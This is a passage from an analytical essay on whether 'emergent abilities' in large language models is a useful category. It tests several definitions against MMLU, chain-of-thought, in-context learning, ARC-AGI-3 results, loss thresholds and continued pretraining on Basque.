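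MMLU meets the scale-based definition within the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families. It doesn't meet it across families, because the 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA scored above chance while older models of about 10 billion parameters did not. It is unclear whether performance on MMLU improves sharply, because Du and colleagues saw a jump under continuous scoring, while the curve was gradual in the study of thousands of leaderboard models. Results also differ by subject, with the most emergence in the social sciences and humanities, according to Berti and colleagues. The jump was unpredicted in 2022, but Snell and colleagues have since forecast roughly where it begins.

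Whether a model's ability on MMLU counts as "not trained for" depends on the type of question. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Wang and colleagues examined Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each task, Wang's team counted how often related phrases from questions and answers appeared together in the training text, then checked whether the models gave higher probabilities to the more frequent pairs. On TriviaQA, this correlation grew with model size, to more than 0.35 in the largest model, and the results were similar on the knowledge-heavy parts of MMLU. On GSM8K and the reasoning-heavy parts of MMLU, the correlation weakened as models grew. Larger models therefore seem to recall more on some questions and generalise more on others, and a single MMLU score combines the two.

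### Chain of thought and in-context learning

Chain-of-thought prompting counts as emergent under a definition based on scale because it helped only large models. Nobody has measured how sharply its effect changed with scale, and published estimates of the scale at which it starts to help differ by a factor of ten. Researchers did not predict this effect because they had no reason to before trying the technique.

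Chain-of-thought reasoning fit the "not trained for" definition in 2022, but it no longer does for current models, because developers now train them to reason step by step. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how chain of thought began as an outside technique wrapped around GPT-3, became an internal project at OpenAI, and reached the public as part of the o1 model. The 2022 comparison between a model with the technique and the same model without it is also harder to make when the technique is built in.

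In-context learning is the original example of an ability nobody trained for, but it fits the scale-based definition poorly. By Olsson and colleagues' measure, every network they studied with more than one layer had it, so only one-layer networks count as the "smaller models" that lack it. If scale means the amount of training, the ability can also disappear as scale increases. Berti and colleagues review work by Singh and colleagues in which two-layer networks acquired in-context learning, then lost it with further training as they moved to a strategy that relied partly on information stored in their weights.

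In-context learning appears abruptly during training, but nobody has shown a similar jump across model sizes. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that nobody had anticipated in-context learning in GPT-3, but Howe has since forecast a simple form of it in small networks. Whether it counts as "not trained for" is disputed, because it may require training text with a suitable structure. The evidence from models' internals is strong only for small networks.

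### Othello and fluent text

The classification of the Othello board representation and fluent text varies most between definitions. Krakauer and colleagues point out that the Othello work involved no scaling, so the first three definitions cannot be applied to it. The board representation does fit "not trained for", since the network was trained only on moves. It is also a leading candidate for internal reorganisation, though researchers dispute how compact it is and whether the network uses it.

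Fluent text fails the first four tests. Fluency is absent from very small models, which write gibberish, but perplexity, the usual measure of fluency, falls steadily with scale and has no flat stretch near chance. Developers can forecast perplexity with the scaling law for loss. Next-token prediction also trains a model to write text like its training text. Rogers and Luccioni treat fluency as evidence that a model can learn a "closed" system such as syntax from enough examples.

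Fluency, however, has some support under the definition in the last column. Krakauer and colleagues describe one study as a candidate for emergence through scaling because the loss on new text fell non-linearly as the network acquired an internal representation of syntax, and this structure seemed to allow a simpler description. The evidence is partial because syntax is only part of fluency, but no one has as much evidence for GPT-3's addition.

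As far as anyone knows, all of these abilities are weakly emergent on Bedau's definition, because nobody has derived any of them in a full-sized model without running it. Rogers and Luccioni reach a similar result with a looser philosophical notion of emergence, which they think applies to large language models and equally to a small network that classifies reviews as positive or negative.

No definition in the table excludes three-digit addition outright, which may help explain why writers use it as an example so often.

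### Removing the solved examples

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (ACL 2024), Lu and colleagues tested whether models still have emergent abilities when the prompt contains no solved examples. Their results appeared to rule out most of the abilities that count as emergent under the scale-based definition.

Berti and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Rogers and Luccioni give the number of models as 18. Without solved examples, the models did only marginally better than guessing, and Lu and colleagues found emergent abilities on only two tasks. The first, Hindu Knowledge, depends on memory, and the second, Nonsense Word Grammar, tests formal knowledge of language rather than reasoning. They concluded that emergent abilities involving reasoning require in-context learning,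 and that instruction tuning improves performance generally without producing genuine reasoning.

The result covers only models from 2023 or earlier, and its interpretation depends on whether in-context learning counts as an emergent ability. For tasks, Wei and colleagues counted only what a model can do with few-shot prompting. Removing the examples therefore changes the ability being tested, and the original results stand under their definition. Under Bommasani and colleagues' definition, many apparent abilities would be instances of one emergent ability, in-context learning. One can say that almost nothing emergent is left only by not counting in-context learning as emergent.

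If larger models simply get better at using examples, and do so predictably, it is reasonable to exclude few-shot performance, because a separate label for each task adds nothing. But better use of examples cannot be the whole explanation. With the same prompting method, GPT-3 needed far more parameters for four-digit sums than for three-digit ones, so something about the tasks must account for the difference. The largest GPT-3 model also solved about a third of three-digit sums with no examples, far more than the next largest solved with 50 examples. So the largest model had at least one ability in Wei and colleagues' table without few-shot prompting.

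Berti and colleagues doubt that Lu and colleagues' findings apply to newer models, citing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 96.4% on GSM8K and o3's 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. These scores are far above chance, but they are relevant to those findings only if the prompts contained no solved examples, and Berti and colleagues do not say whether the prompts included any.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, gives clearer evidence because the ARC Prize Foundation published its prompt. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and contains no solved examples, rules or hints. Models from 2026 can still do well, so language models do not always need few-shot prompts to perform well on unfamiliar tasks. They still rely on in-context learning in the broader sense, because they have to work out each game's rules from what happens as they play.

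### ARC-AGI-3 and the missing scale axis

Each ARC-AGI-3 game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Each turn, the model sees the grid and chooses an action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. It has to work out how the game works and what counts as winning. At least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level the first time they saw it. The official scores for commercial models come from 55 games that the foundation does not publish.

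A table in the foundation's April paper gives the best score at the benchmark's release in March 2026 as 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had reported 0.25% for the same model and a best score of 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The two accounts describe slightly different scoring rules, which may explain the discrepancy.

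In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for the new model on the Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface.

A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months looks like an ability that was missing and then appeared, but some of its steepness may come from the scoring rule. For each completed level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the model used, then squares the result. A model that finished every level with twice as many actions as the person would score 25%, and one that used 26% more would score about 63%. Later levels also carry more weight. In a five-level game, completing only the first level as efficiently as a person earns 1/15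 of the marks, so a model could reach about 0.5% overall by doing that in four of the 55 games.

The squaring probably matters less than this suggests. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people. Most of the rise would then come from understanding more games, which is a real change in ability.

### Why the scale-based definition does not apply

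The rise is still not a scaling curve, because it is plotted against time. Between March and September, models from different companies held the record. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A later model may be larger than an earlier one, or the same size but better trained. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the parameter counts or training compute of these models, so outsiders cannot rank them by scale.

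Even within one company, versions of a model may not form a suitable family. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions, the biggest of which was Sol. The newsletter writer Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI said Sol carried out the final stage of training for Luna, a smaller version. The three versions therefore probably did not share a training recipe, unlike the eight sizes of GPT-3.

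Publishing the training compute would not solve the problem, because a model can also use computation when it answers. The ARC Prize Foundation says that scaling pretraining was the dominant approach from 2019 to 2024, and that a newer approach gives models more computation during the test. It reports that as of March 2026, models without this extra computation still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version of the benchmark.

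GPT-6 Astra shows how much the setting matters. Users can choose how much the model reasons before it acts, and ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort with two harnesses. One of them, Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost of the Standard run | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
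| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% |

On the Standard harness, the scores span 45 percentage points with no change in the model's parameters or training. They do not rise steadily with effort, since the lowest setting that allows reasoning did worse than no reasoning. Cost does not put the runs in a useful order either. Astra's best Standard run was also its cheapest, presumably because a model that thinks longer about each move needs fewer moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* therefore only resembles a scaling curve because it plots score against cost.

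The choice of harness matters even more. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 35.2% on one harness and 96.7% on the other. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and summarise earlier play.

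According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, these settings raised Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3%. That is nearly a fivefold rise, so OpenAI's "tripled" presumably refers to a different comparison. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not a harness built for the benchmark. Whether the ability counts as absent from Sol would therefore depend on how the tester connected the model to the game.

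Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at tasks, also complicates the measurement of training compute. Wei and colleagues surveyed only pretrained models, where nearly all the compute went into predicting text. A developer can add the compute used for reinforcement learning to the total, but there is no reason to expect an operation used for rewarded puzzle-solving to have the same effect as one used for predicting web pages. Some systems also train during the test. The team that won the 2025 ARC Prize competition did this with a model of only 4 billion parameters and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

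### What the other definitions make of it

Reinforcement learning also makes it hard to tell whether developers trained their models for ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's gain, but The Decoder considers reinforcement learning and specially labelled data plausible causes, because Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than on ARC-AGI-3, and it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on puzzles of the same type, though he cannot tell from his test what data Anthropic used.

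The ARC Prize Foundation similarly suspects that models have been trained on material from its earlier benchmarks. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a good deal of ARC material.

Whether the rise was unpredicted depends on who was forecasting, and when. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even when they solved a game. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Alberto made a more accurate forecast after Sol scored 7.8%. He extended the trend and concluded that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. By September, Astra had done so on the Provider Adapter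 harness, though not on the Standard one.

The requirement of internal reorganisation is harder to apply. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote compact notes in its own notation, recording the objects in a game, their positions and the actions it planned. These notes are a coarse-grained description of the game, and on the Standard harness the model relies on them to remember earlier turns. However, they are text the model writes, while Krakauer and colleagues' definition requires summary variables inside the network. Outside researchers cannot look for these variables without access to Astra's weights.

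## Does calling an ability emergent predict anything?

A good category lets people predict things they have not checked. For example, someone who learns that a material is a metal can expect it to conduct electricity. If "emergent" is a good category, knowing that an ability is emergent should let a researcher predict something else about that ability or about others.

Several of the definitions support hardly any predictions. If an ability can be derived only by simulation, as Bedau's definition requires, researchers have to run the model, which they would have done anyway. Knowing that developers never aimed for an ability doesn't indicate how good the model is at it. If past forecasts missed an ability, future forecasts may still predict it. The scale-based definition does a little better, because a larger model from the same family will probably keep an ability that a smaller one has,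 though few people would have doubted that. Wei and colleagues draw a bolder claim from their definition, about abilities that no model has yet.

### From past jumps to future ones

In the abstract of the 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues only raise the question of whether more scaling could bring further abilities. In the discussion, they call tasks that language models cannot yet do "prime candidates for future emergence". Wei went further in the post that lists 137 emergent abilities, concluding that more scaling "would unlock even more emergent abilities".

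This argument relies on a track record, which the paper's appendix reports for BIG-Bench. Before Google tested PaLM, neither LaMDA nor GPT-3 had beaten chance at any size on 87 of the tasks. The table shows which PaLM model first beat chance on them.

| First model to beat chance | Training compute (FLOPs) | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 3.7 × 10²² | 3 |
| PaLM, 62 billion parameters | 2.9 × 10²³ | 14 |
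| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25 |
| None | | 45 |

Of the 87 flat curves, 42 rose within one generation of models, which is a good reason not to treat a flat curve as a limit. But 17 of those 42 successes came from PaLM models that used less compute than the largest GPT-3, which had failed with 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Something else about PaLM, such as its training text, must have helped. Only the other 25 successes, or 29% of the 87 tasks, may have needed more compute than earlier developers had used.

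Even these counts are generous, because models only had to beat chance and two people sorted the tasks by hand. At least one task they called emergent has only 32 questions, few enough for luck to matter.

Wei and colleagues used the keywords that BIG-Bench's contributors had attached to their tasks to look for a pattern in which kinds of task were emergent, and found no clear trend. The highest shares of emergent tasks were in analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic and mathematics had fairly low shares, even though addition is the best-known example of an emergent ability. So in 2022 a forecaster could reasonably expect some of the remaining tasks to rise above chance with the next generation of models, but had little basis for predicting which ones.

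### The Word in Context story

Wei and colleagues' main historical example is Word in Context, a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing scores 50%. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 stayed at chance, while the largest PaLM model scored above chance. With more examples, GPT-3's score rose to about 55% on the development questions, but the gain did not seem to come from scale, and it disappeared on the benchmark's official test.

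Brown and colleagues blamed GPT-3's failure on its left-to-right design or its training objective, and proposed a bidirectional model as the remedy. Chinchilla's later failure gave their explanation some support, because Chinchilla shared GPT-3's general design and used nearly twice the compute.

PaLM succeeded without that remedy. Its 62-billion-parameter and 540-billion-parameter versions both trained on 780 billion tokens, but the larger one used almost nine times the compute, so scale is the obvious explanation for the jump in performance between them.

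The case shows that the proposed change of design was unnecessary, but not that the diagnosis was wrong. A bidirectional model with 175 billion parameters might also have succeeded, perhaps with much less compute. Wei and colleagues also selected this example, and the same ninefold increase made no difference on 45 other tasks.

Before PaLM succeeded, the scale-based definition could not have counted the ability as emergent, because the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models had both failed when prompted with one solved example. Until then, its curve looked just like those of the tasks that stayed flat. The label applied only after Google had trained PaLM, so it could not have helped the company decide whether to train it.

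TruthfulQA is a related case in which the trend was misleading. Larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common human falsehoods, but DeepMind's largest Gopher model then did much better than chance on a multiple-choice version of the test.

### What became of the 45 tasks

The tasks that GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM failed include sudoku, finding checkmate in one move, proofs by mathematical induction, and recognising handwritten digits drawn with keyboard characters. Eight of the 13 visual reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench are among them, and Wei and colleagues attribute these failures to language models not being designed for visual reasoning. Evidence about later models covers only some of the failed tasks.

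The first successes came within months and did not require a larger model. *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (Suzgun et al., 2022) collected 23 tasks on which earlier models had not matched the average human rater. Six are on the list of 45, including multistep arithmetic and tracking objects as people swap them. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks. On several tasks, performance rose with scale under chain-of-thought prompting but stayed flat without it.

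Later results are best documented for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. ARC Prize, which now calls it ARC-AGI-1, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, though on ARC Prize's own test puzzles, not the BIG-Bench version. But models that did no extra computation during the test were still doing poorly in March 2026, and developers may have trained some models on similar puzzles. Scale, in the 2022 sense, therefore cannot explain most of this success.

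A fair test of the original inference would give the 45 tasks, with their original prompts, to a family of models that differ only in scale and extend well beyond PaLM's size. Current commercial models are unsuitable because their developers have also trained them to reason and do not publish their compute. Later models did manage some of the tasks, as predicted, but for most of them there is little evidence either way on whether more of the same training would be enough.

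### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by training loss instead of model size, which might give more exact predictions. Under their definition, an ability is emergent if models with a higher training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved copies throughout training and tested them on twelve tasks, six in each language. When they plotted scores against loss, the points for all three models fell on the same curves. A further 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, gave the same result. Most of the points they read off Meta's published plots for its LLaMA family also fit this pattern, and the exceptions came from the largest model early in training.

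On eight of the twelve tasks, including trivia, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, GSM8K and their two Chinese counterparts, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. The Brier score on the exam questions began to improve before that point, but it was still no better than the 0.75 a model would get by giving each of four options a probability of 25%.

MMLU's curve had a flat part, but the curve for RACE, a reading test with similar multiple-choice exam questions, did not. Du and colleagues hypothesize that MMLU is harder because RACE supplies an article that contains the answer. They did not measure difficulty beforehand to see whether it predicted which curves would be flat.

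The loss threshold can be converted into a size. If the amount of text is fixed and the loss follows a power law with a floor, L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, a model reaches the threshold η when its number of parameters N is

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A similar calculation works for compute. Suppose a developer's best model has a loss of 2.4. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 and no floor on the loss, reaching a threshold of 2.2 takes (2.4/2.2)²⁰, or about 5.7, times the compute. If the threshold is really 2.15, it takes about 9 times the compute. An error of 0.05 in reading the threshold off a plot can therefore change the estimate by more than half.

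This is a forecast, but someone has to find the threshold first. Training a smaller model is sometimes enough to find it. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens took about 2.7 × 10²² operations, an eighteenth of what the 32-billion-parameter model needed for its 2.5 trillion. If the small model crosses the threshold, its developers know roughly when the large model will cross it, even if the large model's early scores are all at chance.

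The method fails for the abilities that Wei and colleagues had in mind, which no model has yet shown. If these abilities appear only at losses lower than any model has reached, small models cannot be used to find their thresholds. Du and colleagues accept that larger scales may not bring new thresholds. The 2.2 threshold also does not apply to models trained on different text or with different tokens, because loss depends on both. Snell and colleagues' thresholds for OpenLLaMA on MMLU are close to 2.2, but this may be a coincidence because the text and tokens differ.

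### Equal loss, unequal ability

Forecasting abilities from loss also requires two models with the same loss to have the same abilities. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, found a clear exception. They adapted copies of Llama 2 to Basque, which had made up less than 0.005% of the original training text. They trained one copy only on Basque and another on a mixture with 20% English.

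The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter model. Perplexity is measured on Basque text. The exams are multiple-choice tests in Basque, on which guessing scores about 26%. The pattern tests use only numbers and letters. For example, a prompt might pair "85, 24, 63" with 85 and "29, 47, 79" with 79, and the model has to infer that it should pick the largest number.

| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Perplexity | Basque exams | Pattern tests |
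|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 13.66 | 29.5% | 49.2% |
| Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5% | 47.8% |
| Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2% | 29.4% |
| Basque only, with averaged weights | 2.71 | 41.4% | 43.0% |

The second and third rows differ by about 0.01 in loss, and the copy with the slightly lower loss did much worse on both tests. Two 7-billion-parameter copies also had close perplexities (3.35 and 3.58) but scored 9.6% and 1.9% on math word problems in Basque.

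Elhady and colleagues traced the damage to the start of training. In the 7-billion-parameter copy that saw only Basque, the pattern score fell almost to zero within the first few steps, then recovered slowly and incompletely. After 100 steps, its weights had moved seven times as far from their original values as the other copy's had, and after 1,000 steps, 15 times as far. The two copies' exam scores did not clearly separate until about step 3,000 of 10,000, and anyone tracking only perplexity and exam scores would have missed the problem when it happened.

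Including English for just the first 1,000 steps prevented most of the damage. Averaging the weights with their earlier values during training, which keeps them from moving too quickly, also prevented most of it and needs no English.

Elhady and colleagues present this as a challenge to the claim that loss predicts ability. Du and colleagues limited that claim to models with the same training text, so this result doesn't contradict it. Perplexity on Basque text also doesn't measure any loss of skill in English, and a measure that covered both languages might have separated the two copies. The gap in exam scores was much smaller for Llama 3.1 (55.8% and 54.8%), which was already better at Basque. Loss seems to predict ability reliably when two models have similar training histories, but not after a sudden change in training text.

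### What a mechanism should predict

Under Krakauer and colleagues' definition, calling an ability emergent should help predict more than when it appears. If the ability depends on a few internal variables that make the weights unnecessary for prediction, researchers should be able to predict how the model behaves outside the test. Krakauer and colleagues expect such variables to help a system with new kinds of task, and give the example of the brain's maps of physical space, which also process non-spatial information. They also expect the variables to provide "levers for control and design", meaning that changing them should change behaviour predictably.

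Researchers have tested the second expectation most thoroughly. Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies from their adding network, and its performance fell to chance, as their account of the mechanism predicted. Yang and colleagues found that altering certain heads in much larger models changed the answers. Both teams worked with finished models, so these predictions concern the effects of interfering with an existing ability.

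There is much less evidence for transfer to other tasks. Nanda and colleagues' network adds pairs of numbers that it never saw in training, but it can add only modulo 113. Its mechanism is very compact but doesn't help it with any other task, so a compact mechanism evidently isn't enough for broad transfer, though it may be necessary.

On robustness, Krakauer and colleagues report that several abilities first described as emergent later turned out to be fragile or narrow. This counts against the original claims but does not test Krakauer and colleagues' own definition, because nobody had first established whether those abilities depended on compact mechanisms. They also cite language models that extrapolate the behaviour of numerical dynamical systems with no further training. This looks like transfer, but the evidence again comes from performance.

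A proper test would start from the mechanism. Of the two imagined models that add equally well, one adds column by column and the other uses thousands of narrow rules. The definition implies that the first will lose less accuracy when the sums have four digits or the question uses unfamiliar wording. Researchers could write that prediction down before running either model. But they could make such predictions only for abilities whose mechanism someone has already found, and according to Berti and colleagues, that hasn't happened for most of the abilities on Wei's list.

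### Another word for surprise?

One could conclude that calling an ability "emergent" tells us only that somebody was surprised by it. Saying that a model can add because addition emerged is like saying that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power. Krakauer and colleagues come close to this view when they write that learning, inference and compression adequately describe most of what people call emergent in language models, including abrupt improvements on benchmarks.

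This is a fair complaint about explanation, but Wei and colleagues did not offer emergence as an explanation. They wrote that there were few compelling explanations for why abilities appear as they do, and they used the word to describe a curve. The usual defence is that the description usefully marks where people should not trust extrapolation. Hu and colleagues make the contrast behind this defence, noting that loss falls predictably as models grow but that nobody has established a comparable law for task performance.

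This defence again has a timing problem. An ability qualifies as emergent only once some model has it, and by then nobody needs to extrapolate to find out whether that is possible. Beforehand, researchers can see only the flat curve. In BIG-Bench, a flat curve was poor evidence of future failure, since nearly half of the 87 flat curves rose with PaLM. This is a substantive finding, because if PaLM had beaten chance on only two of those tasks, extending the flat line would have been reasonable. But the finding is about flat curves, and people could state it without the word "emergent". It also doesn't predict whether a given flat curve will rise, since the rest stayed flat.

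The label is even less informative because it covers curves with different causes. If exact matching hides steady progress, a forecaster should look at the probabilities of individual tokens. If the curve is flat because scores on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions, as Wu and Lo suggest, the forecaster should separate the questions by difficulty. If a network is using its limited capacity for other text, as in Gu and colleagues' experiments, a developer can change the mixture of training text. Someone who knows only that an ability is emergent cannot tell which of these to try.

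Calling an ability emergent is most useful to developers who are repeating what another developer has done. Instruction tuning made small LaMDA models worse and helped only the largest one tested, so a company that tried it only on a small model would have dropped it. After Google published that result, other developers knew that failure on a small model was not a good reason to give up on the technique. They did not know at what size it would start to work for them, and another group soon got it to work on a much smaller model.
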